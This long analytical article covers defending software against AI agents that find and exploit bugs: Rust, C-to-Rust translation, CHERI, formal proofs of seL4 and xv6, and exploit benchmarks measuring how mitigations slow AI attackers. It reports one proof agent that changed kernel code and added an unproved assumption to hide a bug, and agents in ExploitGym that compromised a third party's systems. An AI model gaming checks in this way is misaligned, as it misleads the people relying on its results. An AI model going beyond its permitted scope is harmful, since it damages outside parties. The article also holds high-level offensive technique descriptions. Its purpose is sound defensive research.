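Attackers who can search for bugs with very little effort will still fail if the software has none they can use. Mozilla hopes to reach that point by fixing Firefox's bugs one at a time, but it would have trouble knowing when it had finished. Developers can instead use a language that rules out a kind of bug, run the software on a processor that blocks it, or prove mathematically that the code is free of it. These methods have existed in some form for decades, but the skilled labour they required was the main obstacle to using them. AI agents have reduced that labour for defenders, just as they have reduced the effort of attacking.

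### What the Rust compiler rejects

Rust is a programming language for the low-level work that developers used to do in C and C++. Every value in a Rust program has a single owner, and the program frees the value's memory when that owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through references, but the compiler rejects any program in which a reference could outlast the value. This prevents use-after-free bugs, which require such a reference.

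The compiler often can't know how much data will arrive, so Rust also checks array bounds while the program runs. If somebody sends the 24-byte name from the first section to a Rust program with a 16-byte buffer, the program stops before it overwrites anything. The sender may crash the program this way but doesn't gain control of it.

Some jobs, such as operating hardware or calling a C library, involve raw pointers or other operations that the compiler can't check. Programmers put these operations in blocks marked "unsafe", where they are responsible for making sure the code follows Rust's safety rules. Most of Rust's other checks still apply inside the block.

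Google has tested this on a large scale by writing much of Android's new code in Rust while keeping a lot of old C and C++. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time. SiliconANGLE puts the 2019 share at roughly 75%. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share didn't fall just because other flaws became more common.

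Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust by then, and Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. One bug is too few for a reliable estimate, and people have had much longer to search the older code. A more cautious estimate assumes that the roughly 4% of Android's Rust in unsafe blocks is as buggy as C. Those 200,000 lines would then contain about 200 vulnerabilities, or 40 per million lines of Rust overall. That rate would still be 25 times lower than the rate for C and C++, and Vander Stoep says the data show that this estimate is far too pessimistic.

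Rust had made buffer overflows rare, but there was still one in an image library. As an ordinary mitigation, Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks with pages that no program may touch, so the overflow would only have caused a crash.

### AI agents in Rust's unsafe code

Google published those figures before agents became good at finding bugs. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) used agents to audit Rust where it is weakest. They examined 16 widely used Rust libraries, most of which wrap older C or C++ code in an interface that is supposed to be safe. The agents found 225 bugs that let a program with no unsafe code of its own break Rust's memory or thread rules. The median audit cost less than $50. The agents also found 11 more bugs in the interfaces that let developers write Linux kernel code in Rust.

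In a typical case, a function in a Rust library for remote logins returned text stored in a buffer that belonged to the underlying C code. The C code freed this buffer the next time the program called the function, but the Rust interface did not record that rule. The compiler therefore allowed a program to keep using the old text after its memory had been freed.

Each of these 225 bugs becomes a vulnerability only if someone writes a program that uses the faulty interface in the wrong way, and perhaps nobody has. So they can't be compared directly with Google's single bug, but they do suggest that Google's very low figure partly reflects how hard people had looked. The flaw that Mythos Preview found in a memory-safe virtual machine monitor was also in unsafe code.

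Many of the other flaws that agents find in Rust code have nothing to do with memory. Sergei G (*rust-in-peace*, 2026) searched popular Rust projects and reported 63 findings, each confirmed with a working demonstration. They include crashes on malformed input, extreme slowdowns triggered by certain inputs, and ordinary logic errors, as well as a few kinds of mistake that reach unsafe code. Two were in Chromium's image-processing code and six in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

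An attacker looking for memory corruption in a Rust program can skip most of the code and concentrate on the unsafe blocks and the interfaces around them. The defender can do the same, and so has much less code to check than in a C program of the same size.

### Translating old C

Writing new code in Rust doesn't remove bugs from the old C code underneath it. This matters more now that agents can search old code so easily. The bugs Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, FreeBSD and FFmpeg were all at least 16 years old. Szekeres and colleagues dismissed rewriting such code by hand as unrealistic in 2013.

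In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. The originals had 6,000 to 23,000 lines of C. The agents first reduced each program to a minimal version, translated it, and then restored the removed features in stages, testing the result each time. Each translation cost $460 to $1,780, took 28 to 90 hours, and required a person to step in one to 11 times, for about five minutes each time.

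To measure the effect on security, Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into the JavaScript interpreter mujs and had the agents translate it into Rust. The translation eliminated 14. Four more no longer corrupted memory but could still cause another failure, such as a crash. The remaining two let an attacker crash the interpreter by exhausting its stack, which Rust does not prevent.

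The translated programs were not yet good replacements. All six passed every test the agents had been given, but only 62% to 92% of the tests the agents had never seen. Most also took about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as the originals on a typical test. A company could pay for a lot of further repair and still spend less than on a manual rewrite, but it would need thorough tests to know what to repair. In a comparison run without the gradual approach, an agent didn't translate the largest interpreter and instead had the new program call the old C one.

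ISRG, the non-profit behind the web certificate service Let's Encrypt, expects AI to make moving to a safer language much easier for projects that already have good tests. It also thinks the move remains worthwhile for projects that use AI to audit their C code, because an audit can miss a bug that a safer language would have ruled out.

### Pointers that software cannot forge

Much C code will stay in use for years. CHERI, a system designed by researchers at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, can protect it without a rewrite by changing what a pointer contains. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number, and a program can use any number as an address. A CHERI pointer, called a capability, also contains the limits of the memory it may access and its permissions, such as reading or writing. The processor keeps a hidden bit beside each capability to mark it as genuine.

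Software can make a new capability only from one it already has, and the new one can't cover more memory or permit more operations. If a program writes ordinary data over a capability, the processor clears the hidden bit and refuses to use the result as a pointer. Copying the 24-byte name from the example fails at the seventeenth byte if the capability covers only the buffer. Memory tagging can miss a bad access when two tags happen to match, but CHERI's bounds check doesn't depend on chance or a secret, so an attacker can't get past it by guessing or by reading memory.

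CHERI leaves two important gaps. Compilers normally set a capability's limits to the whole allocation, so an overlong name can still overwrite an administrator field in the same record. Compilers can set tighter limits, but this breaks some existing C programs. CHERI also doesn't stop use-after-free by itself, because a capability remains valid after its memory is freed. The system has to find and revoke old capabilities before it reuses the memory.

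In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (2020), Microsoft researchers Nicolas Joly, Saif ElSherei and Saar Amar estimated that CHERI, together with other mitigations, would have reliably stopped at least two-thirds of the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019. CHERI requires a new kind of processor and recompiled software, so it can't help devices that people already own.

### Difficult to exploit or impossible to exploit

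A bug may still be exploitable even if an expert or an AI model has failed to exploit it. Thomas Dullien, a security researcher, explains why in *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability* (2017).

A programmer has an ideal machine in mind, such as one that stores secrets under passwords and returns each secret only to someone who supplies its password. The real computer imitates this machine, but its memory can be in vastly more states than the ideal machine. A single kilobyte can hold 2⁸¹⁹² different patterns, and hardly any of them correspond to a state the programmer intended.

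A bug lets an attacker push the computer into an unintended state. The program keeps running, and its normal code moves the computer from one unintended state to another, depending on what the attacker sends next. The attacker's inputs therefore act as instructions for a machine that nobody designed, which Dullien calls a weird machine, and an exploit is a program for that machine. The iPhone exploit that built a small computer out of an image decoder's operations is an unusually literal example.

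An attacker can prove that a bug is exploitable by finding one program for the weird machine, meaning one sequence of inputs that leads to a forbidden result. A defender who wants to prove that the bug is not exploitable has to show that no such sequence exists, which means accounting for every state the attacker could reach. Mitigations such as CFI remove some of the weird machine's instructions, but the attacker may be able to write an equivalent program with those that remain. Finding that program is a programming problem, and AI agents are good at those.

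Dullien shows that a proof is possible in a small case. He compares two versions of the password program and lets the attacker flip any one bit of memory, once. The version that stores its data in a linked list, where each entry holds a pointer to the next, is exploitable. He proves that an attacker facing the version with a plain array can do hardly any better than guess passwords. Both versions have the same purpose and face the same attacker, so the difference in security comes entirely from how they arrange their data.

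Mythos Preview's failure to exploit Linux remotely is the weaker kind of evidence, because a better model might find a working exploit where this one found none in several thousand scans.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known proof about a real system concerns seL4, a very small kernel that leaves jobs such as file storage to ordinary programs. Its developers wrote a mathematical specification of the kernel's behaviour and used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof, to prove that the C code never violates it. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), this rules out crashes and undefined behaviour in the C code, including buffer overflows and use-after-free bugs. Later proofs show that the kernel enforces its rules on which programs may read or change which data.

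The original proof holds only if the hardware works as documented, the compiler translates the C correctly, and the startup code, some hand-written assembly code and the handling of processor caches are correct. Later work removed the need to assume a correct compiler on some processors.

Verifying the seL4 kernel took a lot of labour. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C and the whole proof development at about 200,000 lines. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) puts the effort at 22 person-years, or one person-year for every 400 lines of C. At that rate, a million lines would take 2,500 person-years, and browsers and mainstream kernels are many times larger than that. When the seL4 team later added one feature, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

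### A kernel proved in 102 days

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to formally verify a comparable kernel, xv6, a Unix-like system that MIT uses for teaching. It is simpler than a commercial kernel, but it has a file system, runs on several processor cores at once, and was not designed to be easy to verify.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
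|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | about 200,000 lines | about 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | 22 person-years | 102 days, including building the framework |
| What the original proof covers | C source code | The compiled kernel |

Even if both researchers worked on it every day, 102 days comes to about 0.6 person-years. That leaves out the cost of running the agents, which they don't report. It is still a remarkable change from April, when *PROMISE* (2026) noted that AI systems often proved less than 30% of the mid-level steps in benchmarks drawn from seL4 and similar projects.

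The theorem covers everything from the processor to the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", for example, the system can print only that or one of a few listed errors. The theorem also guarantees that no ordinary program can corrupt the kernel. It does not guarantee that the system will ever respond, or that one program can't learn another's data.

The proof checker lets people rely on 1.6 million lines that nobody has read. An agent's proof may be badly written or very long, but the checker rejects it if it is wrong. The agents also made the proof much easier to maintain. Each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the kernel and recompiled it, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

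The researchers still had to do the design. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Agents working on a poorly understood problem would add definitions for days without getting closer to a proof, and they were bad at inventing useful abstractions.

The agents could also prove the wrong thing. One agent, stuck on a function that contained a bug, changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption that hid the problem. Another time, the theorem about surviving a power failure was worthless because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. The agents had noted this in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. A proof checker can't catch this kind of mistake, because the proof of a useless theorem may be valid. Donaldson therefore warns that people need to review and test specifications especially carefully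 when AI writes the proofs.

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten of them in the kernel, including several that could crash it. It also exposed a bug in the official mathematical model of the processor, which the proof assumed to be correct.

### Bugs outside the proof

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The attacking agent did not know that the code was verified. It used automated testing tools for about 19 hours and tried about 105 million inputs.

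It found no memory bugs in the verified code. It did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ software that every Lean program depends on, and a way to crash the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. Nobody had proved anything about either piece of code. The main theorem guarantees only that decompressing the program's own output gives back the original data, but an attacker would send other input. The absence of memory bugs is therefore probably due at least as much to Lean's memory safety as to the theorem.

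In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) studied 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that their developers had advertised as formally verified. Nine were in parts that the proofs did not cover, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, such as a wrong constant. A buyer who had read only that the libraries were "verified" would not have known which parts the proofs covered.

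Proof checkers also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in Lean that the company found while using GPT-5.6. For one unusual request, Lean's compiled code gave a different answer from its logical definition. This contradiction could be used to "prove" anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's core checker was sound, and the flaw affected only proofs that also trusted the compiler. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, so a careful reader could have spotted that this one relied on the compiler.

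These cases do not make proof a weak defence. An attacker facing lean-zip had to give up on the verified code and search the software around it, and a defender can leave less to search by verifying more of that software. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) applies this approach to cryptographic code already in use, with AI systems completing the proofs.

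### Wrong rules and side channels

A program can follow its rules even when the rules are wrong. The iPhone flaw that let an app record without permission would have been possible in Rust, on a CHERI processor, or in a program proved to match a specification containing the same mistake. A proof helps with logic errors only if someone has stated the property that the error violates.

Rust's rules and most proofs also do not prevent side channels, because they cover the results a program computes, not how long it takes. seL4's confidentiality proof, for example, does not cover timing. Researchers could in principle extend a proof to include timing, but they would need an accurate model of the processor's caches and speculative execution, which manufacturers seldom publish.

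### When the mathematics gives way

Cryptography has long been the standard example of a barrier that more effort doesn't overcome. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they affect even flawless implementations. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods.

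Anthropic had earlier used Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use.

The December weaknesses had always existed, but no one had published them in decades of human study. This undermines the distinction defenders have relied on between tedious work, which AI makes easy, and the rare insight that breaks a mathematical assumption. If AI can also supply some of that insight, a barrier that depends on such an assumption is only as strong as the best attack on it so far.

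It can also fail more suddenly than friction. Defenders can watch the price of an exploit fall from one model to the next and plan accordingly, but a mathematical weakness can go from unknown to known in a day, and it affects every system that uses the algorithm. The best preparation is to have a replacement ready that rests on different assumptions. Here, the American post-quantum standards can serve as that replacement. They use different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect them. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to these standards several years from now, but now aim for the first half of 2027.

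## Testing a defence with AI attackers

Developers will not rewrite or verify most of the world's C and C++ for years, so defenders still need to know how well mitigations protect it. They can measure this fairly directly by having an AI agent try to exploit a set of known vulnerabilities with a mitigation switched off, then again with it switched on. If the bugs, the agent and the budget stay the same, any difference in the results should come from the mitigation.

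The tester also needs a check that the agent can't fake. This is usually a random secret stored on the target where the vulnerable program has no permission to read it. An agent that returns the right secret must have broken some security rule. Heelan varied the defences around a single flaw, and other researchers have since done the same with far more flaws.

### 898 bugs, without defences and with them

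*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs and libraries such as FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, the agent received the source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggered it. It had two hours to turn these into an exploit that ran unauthorised code. The models worked without their usual safeguards.

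Old software often has several flaws, so an agent can retrieve the secret through a different bug from the one it was given. A second AI agent therefore read each successful attempt and judged whether the exploit used the assigned bug. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 cases but used the assigned bug in 157 of them, and GPT-5.5 retrieved it in 210 but used the assigned bug in 120.

Human experts checked 58 attempts. A judge built on GPT-5.5 matched their verdicts on all 58, and one built on Claude Opus 4.6 matched them on 56. Both of the Claude judge's errors favoured the attacker, and it was the only judge used for Mythos Preview's attempts, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

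All of those results came from runs with the main defences off. Wang and colleagues then re-ran the successful cases with the defences on. The defences were ASLR and stack canaries for ordinary programs, ASLR and the heap sandbox for V8, and KASLR and restricted user namespaces for the kernel.

| Exploits without and with defences | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
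| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

Four other models exploited between four and 15 cases without the defences and none with them, while Mythos Preview kept 29% of its exploits. Testing with only the weakest models would therefore have made the defences look perfect. With the defences on, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in a version dated 5 March 2026, produced three working exploits, and its GPT-5.5, in a version dated 23 April, produced 21. A test result based on GPT-5.4 would have been out of date by the end of April.

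The ranking of the defences also depends on the attacker. V8's defences stopped 24 of GPT-5.5's 27 exploits but 21 of Mythos Preview's 38. In the kernel, a larger share of GPT-5.5's exploits than of Mythos Preview's still worked against the defences, although the numbers are small.

The agents succeeded with familiar kinds of attack. They got past ASLR by overwriting part of an address and guessing the few bits that remained uncertain. They escaped the V8 sandbox with published techniques, and got past KASLR with data-only attacks and side-channel leaks.

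The defences can still stop an AI attacker. In one case, GPT-5.4 started from a V8 bug that crashed only a debugging version of the engine and caused a harmless error in the normal one. The model turned the bug into a complete exploit with ASLR and the sandboxes off, but could not do so once they were back on.

### From $259 to $1,480

GPT-5.5's attempts cost $34.55 each on average, so all 898 cost about $31,000. Dividing by its 120 successes gives

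898 × $34.55 / 120 ≈ $259

per exploit. Only 21 of those exploits also worked with the defences on, and dividing by 21 gives about $1,480 each, before the cost of the re-runs. By this measure, the defences made an exploit nearly six times as expensive.

Most of the money went on failed attempts. The successful ones cost about $23 each and together made up less than a tenth of the total. An attacker who could tell in advance which bugs were worth trying would pay much less than $1,480.

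An attacker who only wants to get in doesn't care which bug they use. If we count all 210 cases in which GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret, the price without defences falls to about $148. Wang and colleagues have no matching figure with defences on, because they re-ran only the cases in which the agent had used the assigned bug.

### Starting from compiled programs

Attackers often have no source code, but they can compare a program before and after a security update. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 bugs from 53 open-source projects. The AI agents received the old and new compiled versions of each program, with function and variable names removed and no description of the bug.

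| Model | Bugs triggered | Programs exploited | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | $15 |
| Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | $38 |

Even a model that anyone can download could therefore mostly work out what a patch had fixed, but using that knowledge to take control of the program was much harder.

These programs lacked some standard protections. Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 that GPT-5.6 had exploited, adding stack canaries, full RELRO, non-executable stacks, extra checks on common C functions, and the compiler setting that lets ASLR move the program itself. GPT-5.6 still exploited two of the 20 rebuilt programs.

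Both surviving exploits altered writable data outside the stack and then reused the program's own code, so they avoided what most of the added protections guard. The test's set-up also helped them, because in one case the program's diagnostic messages revealed addresses, and in the other the agent could keep reconnecting until it guessed the memory layout correctly.

### How far an agent gets

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show what stopped a failed attempt. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) instead recorded how far each attempt got on 41 known V8 bugs with the engine's defences on. Each model had three runs per bug and 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action.

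The benchmark has 16 checks in five stages. The table shows how many bugs each model advanced to each stage in the best of its runs, with the last stage split in two.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the bug | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Controls objects or memory inside the V8 sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Learns addresses or reaches memory outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 |
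| Redirects the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Runs its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The V8 sandbox lies between the third and fourth rows. Mythos Preview got past that point with 21 of 35 bugs, and GPT-5.5 with two of 13. Some of the other attempts may have stopped because the bug was too weak to take further, so the drop is an upper estimate of what the sandbox and ASLR contributed. The drop still shows where the obstacle is much better than a list of failures would.

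An exploit earns credit only if it works across three rounds with different memory layouts and random values. The agents submitted 429 attempts with hard-coded addresses, and none earned credit.

Mythos Preview's 123 runs cost about $204 each, or about $25,000 in total. That is roughly $1,390 for each of the 18 bugs it used to run its own code. The cost for CyberBinGym was about $1,750 per hardened program, including the first round of attempts. Both figures are close to the $1,480 from ExploitGym, though the agreement is partly luck, since the CyberBinGym figure is based on two exploits. All three tests gave the agent the bug or the patch. Common defences seem to have raised the cost of an exploit from hundreds of dollars to more than a thousand for the models in these tests.

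### Newer models and fresh bugs

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of the model, gives more recent scores for ExploitGym and ExploitBench. On ExploitGym, Astra succeeded in 42.4% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 30.3% and Mythos 5.1 in 30.4%. Mythos Preview had scored 17.5% in May. The comparison is slightly unequal because OpenAI ran its own models without a time limit, though it says they are fast enough for this to matter little. The announcement does not give separate ExploitGym scores with the defences on and off, so it doesn't show whether the defences' contribution to stopping attacks has changed.

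Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that these scores combine five attempts at each bug and give partial credit for the earlier stages of an exploit. Astra's perfect score means that it ran its own code in all 41 cases. Because of the partial credit, Sol's 78.5% isn't necessarily the share of bugs it exploited.

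OpenAI suspects that Astra's training data inflated this result, because the bugs are public. In one case Astra failed to exploit the bug it had been given, recalled a different published V8 vulnerability and exploited that instead. ExploitGym's judge should have rejected such an attempt. Whether it ought to count depends on the purpose of the test, because it is little evidence of how well V8's defences protect against the assigned bug, but the same attack would still work on an out-of-date browser.

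OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 bugs disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39% on this version and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. The fall from 100% can't be put down to memory alone, because the new test measures only whether the agent runs its own code, includes official releases of Chrome, and may contain bugs that nobody could exploit under its rules. It is still a better guide than the first version to how well V8's defences would hold against the next bug.

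In a separate assessment led by its own experts, OpenAI had Astra attack a hardened browser with its sandbox in place. The model found previously unknown flaws and, unlike in the partial browser attacks described earlier, built a complete exploit chain, which ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI reports neither the number of attempts nor the cost, so the result shows that these defences can fail but not how often.

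### How much of the drop is chance?

The fall from 20 exploits to two in CyberBinGym looks like a 90% reduction. Much of it may have nothing to do with hardening.

Wijayadi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 three times on each of 20 tasks, without the added protections. The agent exploited an average of 11.7% of the tasks with one attempt at each, 20% with two and 25% with three. These percentages correspond to seven successes in 60 runs, two on each of two tasks and one on each of three others.

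Each of the seven successful runs was one of three attempts at the same task. Pairing each success with the other two attempts at its task gives 14 pairs, and the other attempt also succeeded in only four of them (29%). An agent that has exploited a program once will therefore often fail on another attempt, even if the program hasn't changed.

At that rate, re-running the 20 exploited programs without hardening would have produced about six exploits, so the fair comparison may be six exploits without hardening against two with it. If the true rate is 29%, chance alone would give two or fewer about one time in 20. Hardening probably did help, but the raw drop from 20 exploits to two makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Wijayadi and colleagues warn that the difference includes variation between runs and some failures to deliver an exploit to the target.

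The problem comes from choosing cases because the agent succeeded on them. Some of those successes were lucky and may not repeat in a second run. ExploitGym has the same flaw, since it re-ran only successes. Mythos Preview seems to be a steadier attacker. In ExploitBench, it typically succeeded in two of three runs on the bugs it exploited at all. If that also held in ExploitGym, re-running its 157 successes with no change to the defences would have produced about 105 successes. The defences would then have removed 57% of its exploits instead of 71%.

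Testing only earlier successes also misses some exploits that the agent could have written with the defences on. Mythos Preview got no second attempt at the 741 cases in which it first failed to exploit the assigned bug, and some of those failures were presumably bad luck. So 45 probably understates how many of the 898 cases it could exploit with the defences on, and the fall from 157 to 45 overstates the defences' effect.

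Other small differences in these tests deserve similar caution. GPT-5.6 exploited 12 of 50 tasks when given only the two programs and ten when also given a description of the bug, though the extra information is unlikely to have made the attack harder.

### Several defences at once

ExploitGym can switch each defence separately, but it only reports results for switching both defences in each category together. The fall from 107 to 25 in ordinary programs could be due mostly to ASLR, mostly to canaries, or to the combination. CyberBinGym changed at least five protections at once. A developer can't use either total to decide whether a single protection is worth its slowdown.

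Individual attempts give some clues about which defences matter, such as the CyberBinGym run that ended at a canary. But a defence's effect isn't always so visible. ASLR can stop an attack without causing a crash if the agent abandons a promising approach because it can't learn an address.

None of the three benchmarks compares results with and without memory tagging, CFI or shadow stacks. ExploitGym also leaves out Windows, iOS and Android. The available evidence on Apple's memory tagging is still a handful of individual attacks.

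### Free failures

Benchmarks usually let the agent fail any number of times. In ExploitGym, the agent could contact the target repeatedly and ask for a clean copy whenever it broke something. This is a reasonable way to measure offline work, but it doesn't measure the protection that comes from an attacker's fear of being noticed.

An exploit that depends on guessing four random bits works one time in 16. An agent with two hours and a target that resets on request will almost certainly succeed, and the benchmark counts this the same as an exploit that works every time. On a real machine, the attacker would crash the program about 15 times before succeeding. ExploitBench distinguishes the two, because an exploit that had to guess four fresh bits in each of the three rounds would pass all of them only once in 4,096 submissions.

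The ExploitGym results probably understate how well ASLR protects a closely watched server. They are more realistic for a service that restarts silently and keeps no useful logs.

### When no agent gets through

A defence may survive a test only because the test ended too soon. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview six hours per case instead of two. Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits late in the run. A short test therefore underestimates the strongest attackers most. All the models and the longer runs together exploited 239 cases, compared with 157 for the best single model in two hours. Some of that increase came from extra attempts rather than extra time.

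Limits on turns have a similar effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the fresh V8 bugs under the 300-turn limit and 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits. Lee and Brumley prefer turns to dollars or hours because prices and response times differ between providers. Turns make sense for comparing models, but a defender needs to know how much money and time an attack takes.

Other failures come from the agent's behaviour. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that a bug was not exploitable, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. In ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 took 22 bugs to the third stage, up from 13, when it got automatic reminders to keep going. The same reminders cut Gemini's count from 16 to eight, though connection errors also ended many attempts early in those runs. A tester who tried only one set-up could mistake any of these effects for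 the strength of a defence.

Test results also depend on the information an agent receives. ExploitGym and CyberBinGym share 41 bugs. Agents retrieved the secret for 18 of them in ExploitGym, where they had the source code, but for only nine in CyberBinGym, all among those 18. Someone who saw only the CyberBinGym results might have thought the other nine programs were safe.

Even a good test with no successes puts only a modest floor under the cost of an attack. If an agent fails in *n* independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that its chance of success per run is below about 3/*n*. If each run costs *c* dollars, the average cost of an exploit is then above roughly

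*n* × *c* / 3

If a tester spends $30,000 running an AI agent against a defence without a single success, this shows that an exploit costs that agent more than about $10,000. Showing that it costs more than $1 million would take about $3 million. Either result would apply only to the agent tested, and another agent may do better. Irregular found that the success rate on its challenges rated hard rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with Astra.

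### What a sound test would report

A better test would run every case several times in every setting, including cases where the agent failed at first. This removes the bias from retesting only the successes, some of which were lucky, and shows how much results vary between identical runs.

The test would also measure each defence alone. With two defences, this takes four versions of each program: one with neither, one with each, and one with both. Five defences have 32 possible combinations, but 12 are enough for most practical questions: none, all, each one alone, and all but one. The all-but-one versions are needed because defences can depend on each other. For example, W^X without ASLR leaves the program's own code at known addresses, where an attacker can reuse it.

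Results should be plotted as a curve showing the share of bugs exploited after $10, $100 and $1,000 of effort on each. A defence that only adds work shifts the curve to the right, and a larger budget eventually overcomes it. If the curve levels off at a lower share, the defence may be denying the agent something that more effort can't supply. A single score after two hours can't distinguish these cases. The curve is still useful once a benchmark is saturated, as ExploitBench now is for Astra, because defences may still change the cost of each exploit even when the agent always succeeds.

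The tester should also record every contact with the live target, and report how many exploits worked on the first attempt, within 10 attempts and within 100. The tester should count crashes separately, because a defender might notice them. These figures would let the operator of a closely monitored server and the maker of an unmonitored router draw different conclusions from the same experiment.

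A large software maker can afford such a test. Testing two defences on 100 bugs, with five runs per bug in each of the four settings, takes 2,000 runs, or about $70,000 at $35 per run. The tester should use recent bugs where possible, name the exact model and tools, and repeat at least part of the test whenever a much stronger model appears.

The target also needs to be isolated from everything else. OpenAI has disclosed that agents running ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. And if an agent steals the secret from the surrounding infrastructure, the tester learns nothing about the defence.

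## Planning for fast attackers: patches, secrecy and detection

The benchmarks gave AI agents a bug and set no limit on failed attempts. Outside a test, defenders have usually relied on time as well. They expected attackers to need weeks to turn a published fix into an exploit, and they hoped to notice an intruder before the intruder did much damage. AI agents now write such exploits within hours, but the speed of detection still depends mostly on the defender.

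### What a patch gives away

Suppose the developers of a program fix the 16-byte name buffer from the first section by adding a line that rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see which function was faulty and what sort of input triggers the flaw. Security researchers call this an N-day, a publicly known flaw that remains on systems that have not installed the fix.

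Open-source projects often publish a fix in their source code before users can install it. For the 18 Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median gap was 19 days. They gave Mythos Preview the code change for each fix, without Mozilla's test for the bug, and asked it to attack the JavaScript engine. The model triggered its first bug in about 12 minutes and had triggered 13 within 40 minutes. Its first working exploit took just under an hour. An attacker who did the same on the day Mozilla published that fix would have had the exploit 18 days before Firefox 148 delivered the fix to users.

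Attackers used to need much longer. The WannaCry worm of 2017 appeared 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used, and a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks. Many update schedules are still based on delays like these. Windows Autopatch, which Xiao and colleagues consider one of the faster services for company computers, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

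Defenders who use AI to find old bugs temporarily make the problem worse. Chauvin points out that each fix reveals a flaw that perhaps nobody knew about, so anyone slow to install it is in more danger than before. There are many such fixes. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October.

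### Closed source and obfuscation

A company that keeps its source code private makes attackers work from the compiled program, but agents can do this work offline with little effort. In the Windows tests, before the agents started, one ordinary tool reconstructed approximate source code and another listed the functions that each patch had changed. This took about two hours for all the files. Mythos Preview then crashed Windows through its first bug in 31 minutes and through all 18 within six hours. Microsoft helps researchers by publishing the names of its functions, but GPT-5.6 triggered 88 of 100 bugs in CyberBinGym without function names.

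Obfuscation means making a compiled program hard to read, for example by scrambling the order of its operations or encrypting the text inside it. Xiao and colleagues did not test it, and it may well make an exploit take more effort. But an obfuscated program still has to run on the customer's machine, so it contains everything an attacker needs to work out what it does. An agent can run it any number of times and watch what happens. Defenders should expect obfuscation to delay an attacker but should not rely on a long delay.

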